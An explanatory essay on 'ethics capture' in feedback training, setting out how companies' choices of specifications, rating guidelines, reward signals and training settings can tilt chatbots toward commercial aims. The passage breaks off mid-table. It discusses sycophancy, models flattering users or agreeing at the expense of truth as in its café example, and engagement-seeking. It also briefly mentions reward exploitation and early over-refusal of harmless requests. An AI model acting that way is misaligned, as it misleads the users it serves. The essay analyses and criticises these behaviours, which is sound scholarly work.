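# Ethics capture in RLHF: how corporate interests can hollow out feedback-based value alignment

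## What ethics capture means and how feedback training works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training chatbots. People compare a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training makes the first model more likely to give that sort of answer. By 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all used RLHF on their chatbots. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) still gives it as a typical method for the last of three training phases, after a model has learned from a large body of general text and then from a smaller, curated one.

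AI companies often say that this training makes their products conform to human values, as Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) observe in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of the method. The feedback comes from people the company hires, and the company also picks the answers they see, writes the instructions they follow and decides how much their verdicts count. Ethics capture is the risk that these choices come to serve the company's sales and growth while the company still presents the result as value alignment. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), companies are marketing "value-aligned" AI to governments, and one parliament chose Anthropic's system because the company claimed its training method was value-aligned, although no independent body had evaluated the method.

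### From written aims to a released model

A language model first learns to continue text and little else. Before feedback training starts, the company usually trains it on sample answers, so that it replies to a question instead of, say, adding more questions.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to assess a plan for a café, and the rent in the plan is higher than the café could plausibly earn. The chatbot could write a warm, encouraging reply (answer A) or point out the problem with the rent (answer B).

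The company first writes down its aims. OpenAI publishes its aims in the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes its own in a constitution for Claude. Both documents are behaviour specifications, or statements of how a model should act. The company chooses what goes into the document and which aim should take priority when two conflict, as encouragement and candour do in the café case.

Staff then gather prompts, and the model writes two or more answers to each. If nobody includes questions like the café owner's, the annotators never judge a case in which candour and encouragement conflict.

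The company pays annotators to score answers, correct them, or compare two and mark the better one. It chooses the annotators and writes the rating guidelines that define "better". Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that OpenAI had selected annotators whose judgments agreed with those of its own researchers. The paper described the wording of the instructions as "a second layer of arbitrary choice", and at the time nobody had published research on its effects.

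The comparisons are used to train a reward model, typically a language model with a small addition at the end that makes it output a single score for an answer instead of text. The company chooses which comparisons to keep and whether to combine the score with other reward signals, such as measures of how users react.

The company then trains the chatbot itself. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The company decides how strongly to optimize for high scores and for how long. It then tests the new version, often against release standards it wrote itself, and decides whether to put it into use. If the results are bad, the company chooses whether to train the chatbot further, delay the release or release it anyway. The cycle then repeats with new prompts.

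This process has a weakness that has nothing to do with money. The reward model learns from approval, and Casper and colleagues stress that training can exploit any difference between what is good and what people rate highly. An annotator who has a minute to read the café plan may not notice the rent. If so, Answer A wins because of its tone, and the reward model learns to score that tone highly.

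### The two formulas

Almost all of this rests on a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

In this formula, r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability that a person prefers A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A scores one point higher and about 88% if A scores two points higher. The assumption, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts it, is that every answer has a hidden strength and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of it. To train the reward model, engineers adjust its scores until the probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

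Each answer gets one score, whoever judged it, and only the difference between scores matters. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer A, the encouraging answer about the café, to B, the candid one. The best-fitting gap between their scores is then about 0.41. The gap would be the same if all 100 annotators were unsure and each had a 60% chance of picking A, so it doesn't show whether annotators really disagreed about whether people deserve encouragement or bad news. If the company had recruited a different 100 people, 60 of whom preferred the candid answer, the gap would have been negative.

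The second formula describes what the chatbot's training tries to achieve:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, π is the model in training and π₀ is the model at the start of the round. E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward, the average score of the answers that π writes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities for answers differ and is zero when they are identical. The company sets the number β, which controls how heavily training penalizes moving away from the starting model. Without that penalty, the model could learn to write strange answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

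*Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows that the best model by this standard gives each answer with a probability proportional to the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β). In the café example, suppose the starting model gave A and B equally often. With β = 1, the ideal trained model would give the encouraging answer 60% of the time, matching the split among the annotators. With β = 0.1, it would give that answer about 98% of the time. Real training only approximates this ideal, but it shifts the answers in the same direction, so a mild majority among annotators can become near-uniform behaviour in the product, depending on how β is set.

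Neither formula has a separate term for ethics. Any change in r affects how the model is trained, whether the change comes from a careful judgment about honesty or from a count of returning users.

Two common variants change these steps. In the first, AI feedback, a language model compares the answers instead of people. In the procedure Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues describe, the model receives instructions, a task and two candidate answers, followed by a cue such as "Preferred Summary=", and what it writes next is taken as its choice. They cite an estimate that this costs a tenth as much as human ranking. The company no longer has to recruit and instruct a workforce, but it picks the judging model and writes the instructions, and it can change both quickly. The second variant, direct preference optimisation, trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Training raises the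 probability of the preferred answer in each pair and lowers that of the other, with the Bradley-Terry assumption and β built into the calculation. The company then influences the result mostly by choosing which pairs to collect and keep, and an outside reviewer has no separate reward model to examine.

### A working definition

"Ethics capture" has no settled meaning in the literature. A working definition, open to revision, is the bending of a stated ethical aim, or of the criteria that measure it, towards the commercial interest of the company that applies it. Three questions put the definition to use in a particular case:

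1. What ethical aim did the company state?
2. How did the company loosen or replace the criterion for that aim, or its enforcement?
3. Does the change follow a commercial interest?

The model for these questions is the study of regulators. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define regulatory capture as a process that repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They argue that anyone who alleges capture should offer an account of the public interest that others could disprove, then show that policy moved away from that interest and that the industry's deliberate actions were enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

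Applying this test to a company changes it in two ways. First, the benchmark becomes the company's own published aim instead of the public interest. Engstrom (2013) complains that arguments about capture depend on knowing what the public interest would have required, which is a hard counterfactual. A company's published aim is much easier to establish. A company that promises little is hard to catch this way, but if it later weakens its promises, the older text still serves as the benchmark.

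The other change is to drop the requirement of intent, which Carpenter and Moss include while accepting that they will miss some cases as a result. That requirement is probably too strict for a training process, where a team may add a usage measure to the reward because the data are available, without anyone deciding to weaken honesty. Under the third question, the commercial interest must instead help explain why the change to training happened or why it stayed. It isn't enough that the company gained.

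Suppose the company promises candour in the café chatbot's specification, but users who receive candid answers cancel more subscriptions. The company then tells annotators to mark down "discouraging" replies. This is ethics capture if the company changed the guideline because of the cancellations, but not if it did so because annotators had found the candid replies needlessly cruel, even if cancellations fall afterwards.

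Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when special interests reduce the benefits of a regulation but the public is still better off than without it. Feedback training can be weakly captured too. A chatbot that flatters café owners a little may still behave far better than the same model with no feedback training, and the sensible response in that case is to repair the guidelines.

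The concept closest to ethics capture is ethics washing, which means adopting ethical language or measures for appearance, with little effect on conduct. A company that publishes a principle of candour but never mentions it to annotators is engaged in ethics washing. In ethics capture, the principle reaches the training and shapes the model, but in an altered form. The two can occur together and may look identical from outside the company.

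Regulatory capture involves two parties, a public regulator and the industry it oversees. In ethics capture, a single company writes the rule, applies it and profits when the rule weakens, so no lobbying is needed. The word "capture" still applies even though the company owns the rule, because customers and governments can fairly hold a company to an aim it has published and used to sell products.

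Ordinary product design can serve a commercial interest without weakening any ethical aim, as when a company trains for shorter answers because customers like them. Honest error is harder to distinguish from ethics capture. Annotators may overrate confident answers because they cannot check them, and the model becomes overconfident even though nobody gains. But an error that raises usage will draw fewer complaints inside the company than one that lowers it, so what the company does after it learns of the error is better evidence of capture than the error itself.

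### Where the idea comes from

The word "capture" comes from "regulatory capture", an idea made famous by the economist George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, although the article does not use that phrase. Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Part of his evidence concerned American limits on truck weights in the early 1930s. Limits were stricter in states where railway freight travelled shorter distances, which made trucks a greater threat to the railways. Stigler saw this as a sign of the railways' influence.

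Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, relay a more innocent explanation. Thinly populated states would have longer rail hauls and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger, so a regulator concerned only with public safety might have produced the same pattern. They write that Stigler assumed private and public interests were in conflict but did not establish it. Claims about ethics capture have the same problem.

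The debate about ethics in technology companies took shape around 2018. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits the term "ethics-washing" to Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May that year. Wagner complained that ethics had become the new name for industry self-regulation. He described a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved, while blaming the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. He listed six conditions for taking company ethics seriously, including independent outside oversight, openness about the reasons for decisions, and a stable list of standards whose selection the company can justify. The last condition is the most relevant to capture, because a company that can revise its standards at will can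 change them to favour revenue.

In slides from March 2019, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2019) defined ethics washing more narrowly and politically, as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He was taking part in one such debate as a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI. Of its 52 members, 23 came from companies and only four were philosophers. He said the group's guidelines no longer contained any non-negotiable red lines. In an op-ed the next month, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he wrote that the talk of "trustworthy AI" used ethics debates as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy". But he also thought the guidelines were the best in the world on their subject. The membership figures show that companies had plenty of opportunity to influence the guidelines, but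 not how much their involvement changed the text.

As accusations of ethics washing became common, Bietti (2020) responded in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*. She accepted that companies were using ethics as a façade, but warned that critics had begun to dismiss moral philosophy itself as a façade. Her point supports starting from a company's stated aim, because corporate interests can distort an ethical commitment only if it was more than decoration to begin with.

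Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, described something closer to ethics capture. He applied the concept of "corporatization" to technology ethics. In corporatization, companies take up a social movement's ideas and end up shaping what the movement says and does. Activists, journalists and critical scholars had developed the criticisms, and companies then promoted a diluted version, so the ethical content survived but under the companies' control.

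Steinhoff (2023), in *AI ethics as subordinated innovation network*, added an economic argument that large companies keep paying for ethics because they get usable research out of it. Academics, charities and start-ups work on problems whose limits the big companies have indirectly set, and the companies adopt the results that let them adjust a product to criticism without changing what makes it profitable. He found ethics washing an unsatisfactory explanation, partly because research on environmental "greenwashing" suggests that audiences are not so easily fooled, which would leave companies little to gain from appearances.

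This mechanism is plausible, and Steinhoff acknowledges that his paper is theoretical and would benefit from empirical work. His stronger claim is that profit and ethics contradict each other so completely that any compromise must favour profit. That claim is hard to use because, if it were true by definition, every improvement a company kept would count as diluted ethics, and no company could be found innocent. The term remains in use, and *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) has since moved the discussion from public statements to the organisational pressures on ethics during development.

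In *The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay in The Gradient, Jessica Dai argues that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". She remarks that focus groups were the original reinforcement learning from human feedback. On her account, it is easier to specify values that make a chatbot generally useful than values that would prevent catastrophic harm, and easier to average people's opinions than to deal with their disagreements. Companies therefore do the easier things, which also sell, and describe them in the language of human values. They produce a chatbot that sounds good without asking whether it is good.

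### When profit and good conduct coincide

The main objection to this argument is that companies often make money by making their models behave well. Customers do not want a chatbot that insults them, invents legal cases or helps a stranger defraud them. Google tells its clients that "values-based AI is good for your business", a line Steinhoff quotes with evident distaste. If that is even roughly true, a commercial motive will lie behind most of the good decisions in training as well as the bad ones, so finding one proves very little about whether ethics has been captured.

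The objection weakens the looser versions of the charge. Dai finds it "a bit too coincidental" that the main lines of alignment research suit product building so well, but that fit is to be expected if being useful to people and treating them decently overlap. She also concedes that there is nothing intrinsically wrong with building products. Carpenter and Moss warn against a similar mistake in the study of regulation. They write that showing a rule serves an industry well is "deeply insufficient" to show capture, because coincidence, mistakes or a policy that served the public could produce the same result.

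The objection cannot show that the overlap is complete. The café owner may well enjoy the encouraging answer, come back the next day and renew the subscription. A company can therefore profit from sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of truth or their interests. If the café fails months later, the owner may blame the chatbot and tell friends to avoid it, in which case candour would have served the company better in the end. But the owner may blame the landlord instead, and then the chatbot's reputation would not suffer. A company also has more than one commercial interest, and the answer that best protects its reputation over ten years can differ from the one that most increases usage this quarter. Someone alleging capture should therefore say which interest, over what period, explains the change.

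The useful evidence about capture comes from cases where a company's stated aim conflicts with its commercial interest. If a company keeps a candour criterion after learning that it drives away subscribers, or holds back a profitable model that fails a release standard, that is stronger evidence against capture than any number of published principles. A single loosened criterion means less than a pattern, because companies have good reasons to revise their guidelines. Some early rules were clumsy and made models refuse harmless requests. It matters whether revisions go in both directions, or whether criteria only ever get weaker and only after they have hurt the business.

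Records from the time of the decision would help more. They could show what the staff knew about the ethical harm, which figures they had and what reason they gave before anyone outside complained. An experiment would be the best evidence. The company could train two versions of a model that differ only in the disputed signal or guideline, and have people with no stake in the outcome judge both against the published aim. If the version with the commercial signal did as well on candour, the accusation would be much weaker. If it did worse and the company knowingly released it anyway, the accusation would be hard to dispute. Companies are well placed to run this comparison, but outsiders mostly can't because they lack the training data, the reward model and the intermediate versions. They have to reason from published specifications, occasional internal documents and the finished models' behaviour.

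## Who decides what the model is trained to value

Before anyone rates an answer, the company must decide what a good answer is. Most of the large developers started from the same three words: helpful, honest and harmless. Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic proposed them in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) because they were "simple and memorable" and seemed to cover most of what people want from an AI system.

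*AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, the 2024 preprint of a 2025 critique by Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, reviews the definitions of helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful model makes a clear attempt at the task, concisely and efficiently, unless the task is harmful. An honest model gives accurate information with the right degree of confidence, so that when it claims to be 80% sure, it is right 80% of the time. A harmless model is not offensive or discriminatory, either openly or through subtext.

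These definitions leave a lot open to judgement. Both replies to the café owner attempt the task, and the one that mentions the rent is more honest. Either could be judged less harmful, because one annotator will think of the owner's feelings today and another of the owner's savings next year. Askell and colleagues admitted that the criteria were somewhat subjective, and wrote that whoever deploys an AI must "take responsibility for the way that alignment is defined". In practice, that responsibility falls to the company selling the AI.

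When Anthropic's researchers collected feedback in 2022, they did little to define "helpful" and "harmless". They wrote that "we simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues think this dilutes ethical standards. Leaving the terms undefined prevents the company from skewing the definitions in its own favor, but it also gives outsiders no definite standard to hold the company to.

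When Anthropic moved to AI feedback, its researchers asked the judging model which of two answers was "less harmful", and told it to choose what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object that this accepts harm as long as the alternative is worse, and that the listed virtues can conflict, as politeness and wisdom may well do in the café example. The objection to "less harmful" is a little unfair, because any comparison of two answers is relative, but comparisons do leave a gap. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so no score marks the level at which an answer becomes acceptable. If both candidate replies flatter the café owner, training still rewards one of them. Someone, usually the company again, has to set the acceptable level elsewhere, for instance in a release standard.

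OpenAI changed the criteria further by turning them into things it could measure. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) describes how its researchers did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They could not measure honesty because they could not infer the model's beliefs, so they measured whether its statements were true. As proxies for harmlessness, annotators marked whether an answer contained sexual or violent content, whether it denigrated a protected group, and whether it was inappropriate for a customer assistant.

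That last proxy is a customer service standard. It hardly counts as ethics capture, since OpenAI did not give up a stricter criterion for it. But it shows how easily a product requirement can end up under an ethical heading, where few people would think to question it.

### What companies disclose about their aims

Chalkidis studied how five companies make these choices by reading their documentation for six model series: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Chalkidis checked the documentation of each series for answers to ten questions. Three concern the aims: what they are, who decided on them, and which takes priority in a conflict. The other seven concern the data: how the company designed the rating task, how it hired and prepared annotators, how it chose prompts, whether it filtered the results, how many judgments it collected,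 how it used them and whether it published them. Chalkidis graded the answers from 0, for no information, to 4, for information complete enough to meet open science standards.

All six series had some version of the three criteria, though "truthful" often replaced "honest". Chalkidis sorts narrower aims under each criterion. Helpfulness includes relevance and clarity, and in some documents positivity and user engagement. Truthfulness includes avoiding sycophancy. A company that wants to engage users without sycophancy needs a rule for cases where flattery keeps people talking, but Chalkidis found very little about conflicts between any of the aims.

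| Model series | Who chose the aims | What happens when aims conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | The researchers, on OpenAI's behalf (2022); later OpenAI itself | Helpfulness first in training, truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation (2022); no later statement |
| Claude | The developers, who said researchers should not decide alone | No guideline for annotators; developers adjusted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness afterwards |
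| Gemini | No clear statement; internal teams reviewed and evaluated the models | "A particular focus on safety", with no method given |
| Llama | No statement | Harmlessness first when annotators wrote sample answers (Llama 2); a tuned mix of examples (Llama 3) |
| Gemma | No statement | No statement |
| Qwen | No statement | No statement |

OpenAI's annotators put helpfulness first when they produced the training data for GPT, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished model. OpenAI reported this mismatch, and its researchers also wrote that the model followed the preferences of a specific group of people, themselves included, rather than any broader notion of human values. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers went further and raised the possibility of an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise. Chalkidis found that later documents did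 not return to such concerns.

Disclosure generally got worse. Most of what Chalkidis could learn came from three papers published in 2022 and 2023, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. No other company in the survey ever disclosed much high-quality information, and these three disclosed less or nothing in their later documents. Only Anthropic published preference data from a surveyed model series, about 160,000 comparisons. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explained in its most recent documents whether or how it used human judgments.

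Alibaba's reports come closer to showing a change in the aims themselves. For Qwen 2, the company wrote that this stage of training aligned the model with human values by making it helpful, honest and harmless. For Qwen 2.5, it listed six criteria for annotators, including truthfulness and harmlessness. For Qwen 3, it wrote that preference training focuses on "helpfulness, engagement, and style". This last description omits truthfulness and harmlessness and adds engagement, which makes it the closest example in the survey of a commercial aim replacing an ethical one. But it is only one sentence in a technical report, and Alibaba may have kept the older criteria without repeating them.

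### The charge of "corporate alignment"

Chalkidis argues that companies train models towards aims that suit the company and need not match the interests of society, and calls the overall result "corporate alignment". On this view, the three criteria are roughly the minimum for a product that is useful enough to sell and safe enough to put on the market. Harms that don't threaten the product get less attention. Chalkidis gives the example of deskilling, citing research in which doctors became less able to do their work after continuous exposure to AI. If developers took that harm seriously, they would sometimes train models to encourage people to stop and think for themselves, or even to log off, but some list engagement as an aim instead.

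The survey can't establish all of this, because it measures what companies disclose, not what they do. A company could consult many people and publish nothing about it. Chalkidis accepts that the record is probably very incomplete and offers explanations for the decline besides secrecy: companies had turned their attention to reasoning and other new abilities, may have had nothing new to report about human feedback, and were replacing much of it with AI feedback. The grades are also one person's judgments, so another reader might have scored some answers differently.

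The findings also depend on the choice of documents. Chalkidis surveyed research papers, technical reports and the safety documents that accompany new models. The documents listed for GPT do not include the Model Spec, in which OpenAI explains at length which instructions prevail in a conflict. So OpenAI did stop discussing conflicts in its technical reports, but it moved some of that disclosure to the Model Spec. That document describes how a model should behave, but it does not show who rated the answers or how much their ratings counted.

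Chalkidis also cites evidence about the values in the data and the models. Obi and colleagues (2024) found that feedback datasets mostly reflected values related to getting information, and much less often values related to well-being or civic life. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied real conversations with Claude and found that the model mainly expressed values of competence and service, while its users expressed more varied ones. Neither result is strong evidence about developers' motives, because people use chatbots largely for help with tasks, which could produce the same pattern whatever the developers intended.

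"Corporate alignment" is therefore a fair description of who holds the power. It is incomplete as an accusation of ethics capture, because a company that never promised to represent society's values hasn't broken a promise by failing to do so. Chalkidis found that most of the companies made no such promise, but Anthropic and Alibaba did claim alignment with human values, which leaves them more open to the accusation. Anthropic based its claim partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a source for its early constitution that it called one of the most representative statements of human values it could find. The declaration is a sensible source, but Anthropic chose it and wrote the principles drawn from it.

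### Company interests in the published specifications

The behaviour specifications allow a more direct test, because each company has to tell the model there how to treat the company's own interests.

OpenAI released the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI said that it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, that developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and that users direct the model's work subject to both.

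The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged and the order of authority essentially the same. The October 2025 version is therefore still a good guide to how that order works. In it, OpenAI (2025) named three goals: to put useful models into people's hands, to prevent serious harm, and to maintain its own "license to operate" by protecting itself from legal and reputational harm.

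Few companies would list protecting themselves as an aim of such a document, and OpenAI deserves some credit for doing so. But the goal can be interpreted broadly, because a chatbot damages OpenAI's reputation whether it helps someone build a weapon or gives a true but embarrassing answer about the company.

In September 2025, a month before that version, OpenAI had already added a section limiting the pursuit of its own interests, headed "No other objectives", according to its *Model Release Notes*. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes this as a commitment to the user's benefit, not to revenue or to time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. This may be the most useful promise OpenAI has made for the study of ethics capture, because someone with access to the training records could check it. Staff would break it if they rewarded a model for longer sessions without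 evidence that users gained from them. However, the promise is weakened because OpenAI also judges which time on the site is beneficial.

The Spec of 2025 ranks paying business customers above users. It has five levels of authority: root rules that nobody can override in a conversation, system rules set by OpenAI, then developers, users, and finally guidelines that give way to context. Developers are the customers who build products on OpenAI's models, and their instructions prevail when they conflict with a user's. OpenAI justified giving them "broad latitude" on market grounds, arguing that developers who restrict their users too much will be less competitive. That works if users can see the restrictions and go elsewhere, but OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that users may not know what instructions a developer has given, and that the two may have different goals. And someone disputing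 a claim through an insurer's chatbot can't easily switch to another insurer's.

Some of OpenAI's promises also apply only to its own products. In ChatGPT, it committed to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information and to being open about the important rules behind the model's behaviour. It encouraged business customers to do the same but did not require it, arguing that the principles may not suit every case and that anyone can use ChatGPT directly.

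OpenAI's record of revisions on user welfare is better than a sceptic might expect. In October 2025 it added a root-level section on respecting people's ties to the real world, which discourages language that could make users isolated or emotionally reliant on the chatbot. Emotional reliance probably brings people back, so the rule may cost OpenAI revenue. Because the rule is at root level, a business customer selling an AI companion can't switch it off. OpenAI added principles for users under 18 in December 2025, and in August 2026 it clarified which kinds of relational interaction are appropriate for teenagers.

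In its October 2026 revision, OpenAI loosened some rules and kept others. It retired most of its detailed guidance on style, which should now adapt to what people prefer. It kept a default of approaching questions objectively, told the model not to take a side merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it, and warned against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". It also moved a rule about controlling the side effects of the model's actions from root level to user level, where users can override it. Mowshowitz regretted that change and the removal of sections on loving humanity and being curious, which he did not regard as matters of style. These changes don't look like a pattern of weakening rules only when they hurt the business. But the new style guidance leaves room for commercial influence, because it is hard to tell from usage data whether something is what people prefer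 or just what keeps them subscribed.

Mowshowitz's main criticism was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases. The café is an easy case. OpenAI wants the model to raise consequences the user has overlooked and then leave the choice to the user, so the chatbot should mention the rent. It would be harder to say what the chatbot should tell an owner who signed the lease yesterday and only wants help choosing a name.

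Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic was franker than OpenAI about money. It wrote that Claude is central to its commercial success, which is central to its mission, but that it does not want Claude to place intrinsic value on that success. Under the constitution, Claude should consider the legal, financial or reputational harm its behaviour could cause Anthropic, but otherwise give the company's interests no special weight. For example, if Claude would help a journalist with a critical story about another company, it should give the same help with one about Anthropic.

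Anthropic asks Claude to treat business customers much as an employee treats a fairly trusted employer. These customers may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests. Anthropic also wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a friend who is good for them, not out of compulsion.

Anthropic also conceded in the constitution that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. That makes it hard for the company to claim later that nobody could have foreseen the pressure, but it doesn't reduce it. Telling a model not to care about revenue doesn't limit the staff who choose its training data and reward signals.

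This applies to OpenAI too. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. OpenAI has at least begun to measure the gap with a set of tests, presented in March 2026 in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). Such tests could reveal capture if scores for candour fell while those for, say, formatting stayed steady. OpenAI writes both the rules and the tests, so the results would be more convincing if outsiders could add their own cases.

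### Asking the public

Both companies have also tried asking other people what the aims should be.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 American adults used an online platform to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The researchers turned the proposals that won broad agreement into a constitution. They trained one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's own. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped.

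Chalkidis reports that the model with the public's constitution was less socially biased on many dimensions and more responsive when people raised contentious topics. It did about as well as the other model on tests of language and mathematics, and people found it about as helpful and harmless. This is better evidence than a survey of documents because the researchers varied the written aims and compared the results. It shows that the choice of author affects the finished model, and it removes one excuse for ignoring the public, that its rules would make the product worse.

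The researchers still had a good deal of influence. They decided which proposals to remove as irrelevant or repetitive, how much agreement was enough, and how to reword a statement so that a model could train on it. All the participants also lived in the same country, although the product is sold in many countries.

Anthropic did not adopt the public's constitution as a whole. Chalkidis cautiously traces one later change to the experiment, a principle in Claude 3's constitution that encourages respect for disability rights. As of September 2025, Chalkidis had not seen any of the surveyed developers regularly use public participation. One adopted principle is a small result from consulting 1,000 people, but it doesn't prove bad faith, since Anthropic presented the project as research and its own constitution already contained many of the same ideas.

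OpenAI's consultations influenced its published rules more directly. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the company said it had revised the Model Spec that February partly in response to outside feedback. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* describes pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed the model's behaviour and some proposed rules. The group was not yet representative, but its feedback had already led to some changes.

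In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of a larger effort called collective alignment. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to a set of prompts, and compared their rankings with what the Spec would recommend. The rankings mostly agreed with the Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI drew up possible amendments and decided which to accept. According to the release notes for the September 2025 version, the process led to clearer wording about when the model should keep system and developer instructions confidential, along with several other improvements. OpenAI declined or postponed other changes, including looser limits on political content tailored to particular groups and on erotica for adults.

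Those refusals don't fit the simplest version of the worry, that a company accepts whatever makes money and rejects the rest, because looser limits on either kind of content might well have brought in customers. The accepted changes are less informative, since clearer wording about confidential instructions costs a company very little. A real test would require the public to ask for a change that is expensive for the company.

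A ranking exercise is unlikely to produce such a request. People who compare sample answers can tell a company which replies they like, but they have no chance to object to its use of subscription figures in training, or to the priority it gives business customers, unless the company asks about those things. The company also chooses the prompts, so it can leave out cases like the café owner's.

### Someone has to decide

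One defence of the companies is that someone has to set the aims. A model trained without particular aims would still pick up tendencies from its training text and from whoever happened to rate its answers. People disagree about what the aims should be, so a vote would only move the decision to whoever frames the question and counts the result. A company can also correct a bad rule in days, and customers and courts know whom to blame for it.

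All of that is true, but the need for someone to decide doesn't justify leaving the decision to the seller alone. In 2025, OpenAI itself listed as one of its red lines that humanity should control "how AI behaviors are shaped". Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, warned in 2022 that tech companies were making these decisions largely on their own, and that doing nothing risked "value questions being answered by commercial incentives". He proposed that people contribute their values and that AI systems simulate the deliberation between them. Chalkidis is unimpressed by this idea, which seems to assume that people can't deliberate well enough themselves. It would also mean that the company being held to account builds the system that represents the public.

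Advocates of pluralistic alignment question whether a model needs a single set of values. Chalkidis worries that millions of people who rely on a few similarly trained chatbots will come to want similar things, and lists several ways for a model to accommodate disagreement. In the café example, 60 of 100 annotators preferred encouragement and 40 preferred candour. A model could present both views in one reply, encourage 60% of owners and warn the rest to match the split, or learn which kind of reply each owner prefers.

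Personal preferences are the most attractive of these to a company, since people tend to keep using a product that suits them, but they are also the easiest to capture. An owner who always prefers encouragement would never be warned about the rent, and the company could describe this as respect for diverse values. Matching the split is hardly better, because the rent is too high for all 100 owners. Pluralism makes sense where people have different values, but it doesn't justify a company telling them different facts. A reply that combines encouragement with a clear warning would satisfy most annotators on both sides, and may be what a decent adviser would have said anyway.

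Consultation has a similar weakness. Constantin reports that when OpenAI published the current Spec, it asked people where they disagreed with the balance it had struck, but asking did not commit it to acting on the answers. A company could hold many consultations, adopt the easy suggestions from each, and truthfully say that the public had helped to write its rules.

This would be harder to do if the company gave up some control before it knew the answers. It could let an outside body choose the questions, including ones about revenue and engagement, and publish every proposal with the reason for accepting or rejecting it. It could also agree in advance to adopt any rule that wins broad support unless it can show that the rule would be unlawful or dangerous. It would then have to add such a rule to the specification even if doing so would lose subscribers.

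## How rating guidelines direct the people who give feedback

A rule in a behaviour specification changes a chatbot only if it affects the training, for example through the rating guidelines that annotators follow. The company then describes the annotators' verdicts as human feedback, but the more closely it directs the annotators, the more their verdicts reflect the company's judgment.

### Three roles for an annotator

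Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles an annotator might have. In the first, extension, the annotator tries to judge answers as the designers would, because the designers don't have time to judge every answer themselves. The designers have no reason to keep a verdict they disagree with.

The second is evidence, where the annotator tells the designers something they don't already know, such as whether a medicine's dosage is correct or what a community finds offensive. The third is authority, where the annotators decide on the public's behalf, as a sort of "mini-legislature", and the designers have reason to comply even if they think the decision is wrong. Nobody gets that authority just by being hired to rate answers. Coyne argues that a group of annotators could have it if they were a random or representative sample of the population and the company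 agreed to let them decide.

Companies rarely explain which role they have in mind for annotators, but the way they organise the work is a good clue. An important example is the use of gold labels, which are answers the company fixes in advance and uses to check annotators' work.

| Role | Whom the company should pick | A typical question | How to check the work | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
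| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which answer best fits company policy? | Gold labels, or agreement between annotators | Error, so a majority verdict is usually enough |
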